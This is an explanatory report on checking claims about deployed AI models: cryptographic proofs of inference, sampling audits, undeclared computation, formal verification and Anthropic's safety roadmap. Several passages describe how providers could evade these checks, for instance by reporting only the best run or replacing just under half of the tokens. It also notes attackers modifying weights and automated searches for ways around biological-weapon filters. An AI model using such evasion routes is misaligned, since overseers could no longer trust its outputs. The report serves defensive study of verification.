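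To attach proofs to its answers, a provider has to serve the whole-number version instead of its usual system, and the evaluator has to test that version too. Solberg's software for serving it generates text as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single user, but at 79% of the speed for a batch of 32.

Customers should also check how much of the answer the proof covers. FlashProve checks one token per request by default, though an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve does not cover random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and its proof remains valid if the provider cuts the answer short. Solberg's competing system covers every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. This comparison is Solberg's own. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve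 handles at most 1,024 tokens, does not hide the model's architecture, and might leak information about the weights through the time a proof takes.

### Proving a test score

A test is a series of model runs followed by a calculation of the score, so a developer can prove a test result too. In a scheme that Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer fixes its secret weights with a hash commitment, proves the model's output on each item of a dataset, and packages the proofs as evidence for the claimed score. A customer can later ask for a proof that an answer she received came from weights with the same commitment.

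These proofs support two of the three claims in "The model answering you is the one the outside evaluator tested, and it passed." The proofs of the test support the event claim, and the proof attached to the customer's answer supports the identity claim. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers proving which version of a model is running technically tractable and commercially useful. Developers might want such proofs for their own protection, since they would also reveal whether an intruder or employee had tampered with the model.

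At Solberg's prices, proving a test of 500 harmful requests would cost about $32 and take one GPU 13 hours, if each request and its answer came to 4,096 tokens. Cost is therefore not an obstacle for a test of this size on a model of that size. The harder part is deciding whether each answer was a refusal. If a second language model does this, the developer has to prove its runs as well, and if people do it, the customer has to trust them.

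If the model picks its words at random, the developer could still run the test many times and publish a proof only for the best run. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, after the developer has fixed the weights. Repeating the test then gives the same answers. If the developer already knew the questions, it could still try the test on several slightly different models beforehand and submit the best one.

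*zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses that problem by having the auditor choose the inputs after the developer has fixed the model's weights, just as the verifier in Freivalds' check chooses r after the server has fixed C. The developer then proves how well the model meets its training objective on those inputs. For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model (125 million parameters) and 130.6 seconds for the largest (13 billion). These times cover only part of the computation, and the paper estimates some of its figures from measurements at other sizes. A score for predicting text also does not show that a model refuses harmful requests.

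FlashProve also makes it harder to link an answer to a test, because the provider has to replace its published fingerprint of the weights after about 16 million requests. The fingerprint includes random data to hide the weights, so a new one would look unrelated to the old one even if the weights had not changed. The provider would then need to prove that both fingerprints came from the same weights, or customers could no longer check that the evaluator's report applied to the model answering them.

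### Recomputing answers instead of proving them

An auditor who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. Requiring an exact match would raise false alarms, because computers round differently even when they run the model correctly. The auditor instead feeds the prompt and the claimed answer through the model and looks for differences larger than rounding could cause. This is faster than generating the answer again, since the model can process all the tokens together.

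*TOPLOC* has the provider store a compact record of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network), using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. DiFR, a related 2025 method, reruns the model with the same random seed and measures how much the provider's output differs from the expected output.

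*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that these methods need the weights, the full prompt and the seed, none of which the customer of a closed model normally has. They suit an auditor with access to the model, or users of an open model that someone else hosts. For a closed model, the customer must trust the auditor, so the check becomes third-party attestation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that does not require the customer to hold the weights. The provider commits to all the intermediate values with a hash, then reveals those along a few randomly chosen paths through the network, with the weights involved. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, and each opening took a tiny fraction of a millisecond more. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. However, the newer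 method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB against zkLLM's 183 kB, and it reveals some of the weights. The method is also easier to cheat, because the chosen paths may miss the changes if a provider alters only a few neurons.

Signing each answer takes even less computation, but a signature shows who sent the answer, not how they computed it. Song observes that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Anthropic blurred the difference between signing and proof when it described its planned "provable inference" prototype as a way of "signing" model outputs.

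### How many answers to check

An auditor who can't check every answer can check a random sample. Suppose a provider alters 1% of its answers, and a check always detects an alteration. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an unaltered answer, so the probability that 300 checks miss all the altered ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Share of answers altered | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
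|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost zero | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

The total number of answers hardly affects how well sampling works, so 300 checks are about as good for a billion answers as for a million. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that saves money by sending a large share of its traffic to a cheaper model. It is nearly useless against a provider that alters answers for a single customer. That customer would need a proof or a check of her own answers.

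The calculation also assumes perfect checks. If checks detect only half of the altered answers, the chance that 300 checks find nothing rises from 5% to 22%. The auditor could tighten the tolerance, but honest answers would then fail more often. If one honest answer in 1,000 fails because of rounding, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor needs to decide beforehand how many failures would count as evidence of cheating.

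Sampling can make cryptographic proofs affordable. A provider that proves one answer in 1,000, at 50 times the cost of generating it, raises its computing bill by only 5%. The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick, or it can run the stated computation for those alone. It should also have to finalize its records before the auditor picks.

### When is it a proof?

A method deserves to be called a proof if its designer states exactly what it proves and gives a justified limit on how often a false statement could pass. *TOPLOC* reports no errors in its tests, which is good evidence that the method catches the substitutions tested. But it gives no such limit for an adversary who designs a new substitution to stay within the method's tolerance.

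FlashProve-Next, Song's own proposal and separate from Anthropic's FlashProve, shows why the exact statement being proved matters. The provider serves its usual floating-point model and proves only a random sample of the computation, within a tolerance for rounding. Song gives a limit on the chance of error and has formally verified much of the argument. But at the default settings, the provider proves only that less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens broke the rules, which is weaker than proving "this model wrote this answer". Song acknowledges that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and always pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

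Outsiders also need enough detail to examine the argument. Attestable, a start-up, announced zero-knowledge proofs of inference in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results. The speeds are plausible next to those of the other systems. But Attestable had still not published its code by November, according to Infobae, and without it nobody outside the company can try to forge one of its proofs.

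Published code leaves a smaller gap. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code all match. The formal guarantee covers a slow verifier written in Lean. The faster verifier meant for everyday use has agreed with it on every test proof, but this is again evidence from testing rather than proof.

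### Computation that nobody declared

A proof covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove. Suppose a developer reports serving ten million answers in a month and proves that the tested model produced every one. All ten million proofs could be valid even if the developer also ran an untested model on other machines. The proofs contain no information about those machines, so closer checking would not reveal the untested model.

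The developer needs a record of a computation to show that it ran it, but to show that it ran nothing else, it has to account for everything its machines did and show that it has no other machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges in verifying agreements between states.

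A negative claim is easier to prove if it concerns a fixed collection. For example, a developer could make a hash commitment to a dataset and prove that none of the evaluator's 500 questions appears in it word for word. To show that it trained the model on that dataset and nothing else, the developer would also have to prove the training run. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a month of training would take about 83 years to prove on the same hardware. Even with that proof, a search for exact matches would miss translated or reworded questions.

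Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat declared and undeclared computation as separate problems. For declared work, inspectors confirm that models and outputs were generated as claimed and that the models have the required properties. Cryptographic proofs and recomputation can help with both. For undeclared work, inspectors have to account for all the use of known data centres and find any hidden ones. The report describes six layers of verification that could together cover all of this:

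| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they run | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers might be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work explains the total | Needs new sensors and separate trusted computers |
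| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors find inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden sites and projects | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Proofs and physical inspection could work together. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and sensors measure power use that suggests all of them were busy for a month. If the declared work would have kept only 7,000 chips busy, the operator has to explain the other 3,000. But the inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work ran. If that estimate could be off by 10% of the centre's capacity, an operator might hide the work of 1,000 chips.

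Baker and colleagues say that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, and that the layers are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Their report is a working paper without formal peer review, and many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research advances substantially. The three layers that rely on people are available sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

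The two reports also differ on how small a hidden project could be and still matter. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules for computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort.

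A proof attached to an answer is enough for a customer who only wants to know which model produced it. A regulator or rival developer who relies on a broader promise, such as "We run no model that the outside evaluator has not tested," needs more, because that promise rules out untested models on every machine the developer controls, including any it has not disclosed.

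## Formal proof that a system meets a specification

A formal proof can rule out bad results in advance for every input in a stated range, whereas a cryptographic proof can show that the tested model wrote a particular answer, even if that answer is harmful, such as instructions for making nerve gas.

Any formal guarantee has three parts. The description sets out how the system works, for example by listing a network's weights and operations. The specification is the property the system must have. The derivation shows, step by step, that anything matching the description has that property. A computer can check the derivation, but the derivation cannot show that the description matches the real system. An engineer's proof that a bridge design will hold ten trucks does not cover a bridge built with weaker steel.

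### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂)

The relu function, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose the specification is that y is at most 1.5 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Here x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so relu(x₁ − x₂) is between 0 and 1. Since relu(x₂) is also between 0 and 1, y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method ignores that both terms depend on x₂. The first term can reach 1 only if x₂ is 0, and the second only if x₂ is 1.

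Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first relu changes nothing, so y = x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the first term is 0 and y = x₂. Either way y is at most 1, so the specification holds.

A verifier (here, a program that searches for such proofs) can also split the range of x₂ into pieces and apply interval bounds to each, or replace relu with a straight line that never falls below it. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so y is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5.

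| Method | Proven limit on y | Proves "y is at most 1.5"? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 | No |
| Interval bounds, x₂ range cut in 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Interval bounds, x₂ range cut in 4 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Straight-line bound | 1.5 | Yes |
| Two cases, with algebra | 1 | Yes |

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks because each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers therefore start with straight-line bounds and split only where those are too loose.

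At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, y is 3. The theorem still holds, because it covers only inputs between 0 and 1. But if a faulty sensor feeds the network a 3, the guarantee no longer applies, and the proof provides no way to detect this.

### What verifiers can prove about larger networks

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) listed 13 tools. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. It settled 94% of the problems, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.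 The participants chose the main track's problem sets by vote, so the 94% is not a success rate for verification in general.

The winner's results on five of these sets show what current verifiers can handle:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of flight states | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
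| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 36 refuted, of 45 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence get the right class | 418 proved, 662 refuted, of 1,080 |

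The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier proved every property of the largest network in the table, while no tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign classifiers. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the range of inputs. The 18 proofs about VGG16 cover small changes to particular images, so they give no guarantee about a new photograph.

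The transformers are the most relevant to chatbots, since language models use the same basic design. These two had only two or three layers, and the researchers who proposed them had simplified the design to make verification easier. Another tool, ACT, was reported to have proved all 200 transformer problems. This result should be treated with caution, because the researchers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose a faulty verifier. Solberg produced a cryptographic proof for a language model with 32 billion parameters, more than 400,000 times as many as either transformer has. This is possible because the cryptographic proof covers only one run of the model, while a formal proof has to cover every input in a range.

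Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it still gets more answers right than a verifier can prove robust. One image classifier in the competition, trained this way, labelled 85.4% of test images correctly. The verifier could prove for only 60.3% of test images that small pixel changes would not alter the correct label. It ran out of time on another 14.3%, even with 1,000 seconds for each image, so the share of images that withstand such changes may be higher.

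A bug can also make a verifier "prove" something false, even though a formal proof in principle leaves no chance of error, not even the tiny one that a cryptographic proof allows. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one, in a set where the proposers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network that barely meets its specification in the proof may violate it when run.

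A verifier could instead output its whole derivation for a small, separate program to check. Relying parties would then have to trust only the checker. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

### Using an explanation of the model

Verifiers like these mostly work through a network's arithmetic without using information about what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how the model does its task.

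Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can test each model on all of them, and the resulting list of answers proves the model's accuracy. This brute-force approach soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer, because each extra number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

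By examining the weights, the researchers found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy whatever they attend to most. This explanation let them check many inputs together:

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model into parts and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
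| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The proven figure drops because an explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and a proof has to use the worst case for the rest. If each of ten components might shift the result by one unit, and nobody can show that the shifts cancel out, the proof must allow for a shift of ten. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle. It would presumably be worse in a model with a hundred layers than in their one-layer model.

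Later work also used the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a more faithful explanation supports a tighter bound with a shorter proof. At least for a small model, an outside evaluator could test a developer's account of how the model works by checking what accuracy can be proved from that account.

An accuracy bound is a weak safety guarantee. A model with a proven accuracy of 95% may fail on one input in 20, and an attacker will look for those inputs. The proof also needs a definition of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a safe reply to a medical question.

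### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, not just about its outputs. Their argument begins with the limits of testing, which covers only a sample of inputs. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper concludes that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, and that this requires three components:

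- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can cover what a chatbot writes but not what happens when somebody follows its advice.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

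The verifier can sometimes check each output of an AI system before anybody uses it, instead of analysing the system itself. Suppose a language model translates a program from C into Rust. If the verifier proves that the two programs behave identically, it doesn't matter how large or poorly understood the model is. This approach avoids the size limits of neural network verifiers, provided that somebody can write a specification for the output.

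Critics have objected to each link between such a proof and real-world safety.

### Can anyone specify harm?

A specification might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could substitute something easier to measure, such as the absence of certain dangerous instructions, but a capable system under pressure to meet that standard may find harmful answers that satisfy it. Even a flawless proof that a system meets its specification doesn't narrow the specification gap, which is the difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted.

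Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, but reply that narrower tasks have usable specifications, such as a requirement that a DNA synthesis machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian. They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs.

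The first two replies work well for machines with a narrow job, but the objection still stands for a general-purpose assistant. The third reply is less convincing because human judges can assess a chatbot's answers one at a time without writing down a definition of harm. Their judgements give no guarantee about the next answer, but they don't depend on a formula that might be wrong.

### Is the world model right?

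Even the DNA machine becomes difficult to verify if the specification covers any sequence that could cause disease, instead of a fixed list. The proof then needs a model of how molecules affect the human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues more generally that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would lack accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

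Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety has at least a 90% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps, that figure falls to 37%. The calculation is sound, but someone has to justify the 1-in-1,000 figure, in practice by comparing the model's predictions with observations, which are scarcest for rare and new situations. The guarantee therefore still has some of the weakness of testing that it was meant to overcome.

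They also argue that good enough world models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. That may be true, but the system's knowledge could be stored in weights that no human can audit. People are especially hard to model. According to the paper, a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both accurate and easy to understand, so it suggests allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead. This makes the assumption safer, but less can be proved from it. For example, hardly any answer is provably harmless if a reader might do anything with it.

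Their best reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model puts them in writing, so a regulator can challenge any it doubts. That benefit comes from disclosure and doesn't depend on the proof succeeding.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that refine a formally analysable world model as they act, measure its errors and correct departures from the specification. The paper presents a research vision rather than a working system, though it cites separate results that support parts of the idea.

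### From the proof to the machine

A proof about a program normally assumes that the hardware runs the program correctly, and attackers can exploit this assumption. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row and change data that the program never touched. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical flaws of this kind.

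One proposal is to extend proofs down to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, memory and processors that come with physics-based proofs and reveal any tampering. Larger systems would then combine these parts. This would remove some trust assumptions, but a proof about a chip's design still applies only to chips that match the design. Somebody would have to inspect the chips the factory makes, and a customer would need remote attestation or something similar to know that her provider uses chips that passed inspection.

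### When AI writes the proof

Formal proofs have traditionally taken a lot of skilled labour. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the work took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools.

AI could make formal proofs much cheaper to produce, because the relying party doesn't have to trust the AI that writes them. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid steps, whoever or whatever wrote them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. In 2025 the start-up Harmonic reported that its AI system had written machine-checked proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But competition problems are short and precisely stated, which is rarely true of commercial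 software.

AI can also write verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second at the 2026 competition, settling 98% as many main-track problems as the winner, with no recorded errors. This is evidence from testing, though, so users still have to trust the AI-written program when it reports that a property holds. With a machine-checked proof, they need to trust only the checker.

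When derivations take less work, most of the work left in producing a guarantee is in its other two parts, the description and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help there too, by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. People would still have to decide which one they meant. They should be particularly careful if one AI system writes both the program and the specification, because it could choose a specification that is easy to prove but of little use.

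### How much of "it passed" could a formal proof cover?

A proof that the model refuses every harmful request would be the most valuable result for the claim "The model answering you is the one the outside evaluator tested, and it passed". Nobody can produce this proof today, because the model is too large and "harmful" has no adequate specification.

A proof about a small filter in front of the model is more realistic. The 2026 competition includes small networks that classify sentences, and the benchmark's proposers suggest using such networks to screen inputs to larger systems. The networks come from work on medical questions and on people asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the network classifies. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, treated each resulting list as a point, and drew the smallest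 box that contained the points. The verifier then tried to prove that the network classified every point in the box correctly.

Even this proof has a specification gap, because a rewording that the researchers didn't generate may fall outside the box. The box can also contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

Formal proof is better suited to the ordinary software around the model. "The server sends no answer unless the hash of the loaded weights matches the one in the evaluator's report" is an exact specification for a fairly short program. Proving that the program meets it would rule out bugs in the check and so support the identity claim, but the customer would still need a hardware attestation to know that the server runs that program. Developers could also prove that the scoring program adds up results correctly and reports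 a pass only at 475 refusals or more, but not that every answer it counts as a refusal is one.

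## Whether a safety roadmap is a promise

Developers also say what they will do, and no hash, audit or proof can confirm an act that hasn't happened yet. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. A customer can still ask whether the roadmap is a promise, because the answer affects what she may fairly expect and whether the company wrongs anyone if it doesn't follow through.

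A roadmap commitment is a developer's published statement of what it will do by some date. The term leaves open whether the statement binds the developer.

### Five ways to talk about next year

Suppose a developer wants to tell its customers that outside evaluators will test all its models next year. The statement could take five forms:

| Form | Example | If the developer releases an untested model |
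|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "We expect evaluators to test every model we release." | The developer was mistaken |
| Statement of intention | "We intend to have every model tested." | It may simply have changed its mind |
| Public goal | "Our goal is to have every model tested, and we will report whether we did." | It fell short and has to report this |
| Promise | "We promise you that we will have every model tested." | It has wronged the people it promised |
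| Legal duty | A statute or contract requires the tests. | A court can impose a penalty or award compensation |

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that some sentences perform an act instead of describing one. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise. Austin distinguished two ways this can go wrong. The act fails if the speaker has no standing to perform it. For example, someone who makes a promise on a company's behalf without its authorisation hasn't committed the company to anything. An insincere promise is still a promise, so a company can't escape one by showing that it never meant to keep it.

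John Searle listed the conditions for a promise in *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker must describe a future act of her own that the hearer would want, and it must not be obvious that she would do it anyway. Most importantly, she must intend her words to place her under an obligation. This condition separates a promise from a goal. A restaurant owner who announces that she aims to open a second branch by summer isn't obligated to her customers to open it.

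In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon puts more weight on the expectations a speaker creates. If I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want that assurance, and we both understand this, I must do it unless you release me or I have a special justification. He adds a weaker principle: if I have led you to rely on me, even through carelessness, and you stand to lose a lot by it, I must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning can be enough.

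Suppose a hospital reads that a developer plans to have its next model tested. If the developer drops the plan, it may only need to warn the hospital early enough for it to choose another supplier. But if the hospital asked for an assurance and the developer gave one, the developer needs the hospital's consent to drop the plan.

### Five questions about Anthropic's Roadmap

In the policy that requires the Roadmap, Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will openly grade its progress. On Searle's account, that description is nearly enough to show that the Roadmap isn't a promise, because it tells readers that the company does not intend to take on an obligation. On Scanlon's account, a disclaimer isn't decisive, so it helps to ask five questions about how the Roadmap works in practice.

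Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has several audiences, but the company doesn't single out any of them as the addressee to whom it owes the result. It wants the goals to act as a "forcing function" that gets its own departments to cooperate. It also hopes other developers will copy the idea, and thinks policymakers and customers should know where safety practices are heading.

Every goal in the roadmap has a target date, but outsiders can check some goals much more easily than others. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic is due to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Anyone will be able to see whether it did, although a goal that allows either outcome is easy to meet. An earlier goal was to write an internal report on data retention, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that this report exists.

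Anthropic states that the goals in its roadmap may change. The one limit it accepts is that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it. An outsider can see that a goal has changed but usually can't tell why.

Anthropic can change the Roadmap without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The policy requires board approval for changes to the policy itself, but not for changes to the Roadmap.

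Anthropic must discuss changed and missed roadmap goals in its Risk Reports, so missing a goal could embarrass the company. Missing one does not oblige it to pause training or pay anyone.

The individual goals therefore look much more like public goals than promises. Anthropic makes firmer commitments about the Roadmap itself, saying without qualification that it will maintain one, report whether it achieves the goals, and keep past versions available. It is free to drop a goal, but deleting one without saying so would break its commitment to report.

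### What happened to the goals

The Roadmap and its archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), record twelve goals set between February 19 and October 19, 2026, eight of them in February.

| Goal | Target | Changes | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Reported complete on April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | None | Completed early, on March 29 |
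| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10 | Retired October 19 |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than a bug bounty does | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed early, on October 6 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Keep and analyse central records of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
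| Improve security "across the board" | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added October 19 | Open |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase (set in April) | May 15, 2026 | Moved May 5 to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" in substance |
| Prototype of provable inference (set in April) | September 30, 2026 | Renamed October 19 | "Broadly achieved", "in full" |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators (set in October) | December 15, 2026 | New | Open |
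| Policy framework on the pace of AI development (set in October) | January 15, 2027 | New | Open |

Anthropic reported six goals as complete, retired one and left five open, grading every result itself. Completing six of seven closed goals is hard to interpret as a success rate because the company also chose how difficult the goals were. For example, it said in February that it was highly confident of finishing the data retention report and starting the moonshot projects.

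The bug bounty result is the most informative because Anthropic gave figures. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws, in this case ways around the filters meant to stop Anthropic's AI model Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system to look for such flaws and compared it with bounty participants on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

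The original goal was to match the *collective* abilities of the participants. Beating the best single entry on each question is good evidence of that, but a hundred weaker entries might together reveal more kinds of flaw than one excellent entry. Anthropic judged that its findings were also more substantial in aggregate. It planned to publish more detail, which outsiders would need in order to check that judgement.

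When Anthropic moved the date for the mock research environment, it said it wanted to use the staff and resources for more urgent security improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, a central part of the project, would be feasible within one or two years. The first reason is a change of priorities, while the second is closer to an inability to deliver. Anthropic later built test environments and listed the controls it would need, but it did not focus on the physical security the project was also meant to simulate.

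The Constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. In February the company aimed to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a reader who cared about the date would probably call it a change. Suppose Anthropic revised the text internally on January 1 and deployed a model trained on it on June 1. If the internal revision counted as relevant, the target date would be April 1 under the first wording and August 30 under the second.

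The Constitution goal also included a regular check of training data and thorough attempts to find faults in Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. Anthropic tried the data check, found that it caught nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also said it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended when drafting the goal. It then retired the goal, 18 days after the target date. Dropping an unproductive check seems sensible, but Anthropic fell short on testing its safety arguments. "Partly missed" would be a more accurate grade in the table, but Anthropic did not use that grade.

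### The "provable inference" goal

Provable inference was not among the seven candidates Anthropic listed in February for its moonshot security projects, but it was one of the two projects the company announced on April 2. Anthropic committed to developing, by September 30, a prototype of a technique for "reliably, provably 'signing' AI model outputs", so that it could attribute each output to a specific set of weights.

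Anthropic wanted the technique mainly to protect itself from very sophisticated attackers, who might get into its systems and modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. Checking which weights had produced an output would make such a change easier to detect. The goal did not include giving customers a way to make the same check.

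On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs on production inference, the systems that serve real requests. While developing it, the company had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already helped it catch "one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic believed that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full". Because "broadly" and "in full" conflict, the wording leaves some doubt about whether anything was missing.

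The same update renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification". Anthropic explained that its original aim was high assurance that nobody had tampered with its stream of tokens. It said that it could achieve this in several ways, and that the old name suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary.

This explanation is reasonable as engineering, because Anthropic holds the weights and can recompute a sample of answers instead of proving them. The signatures alone could not show which model computed the tokens. Catching a harmless glitch suggests that the signature check works in at least one case, but it is weak evidence that the system would stop a skilled attacker who had stolen the signing key.

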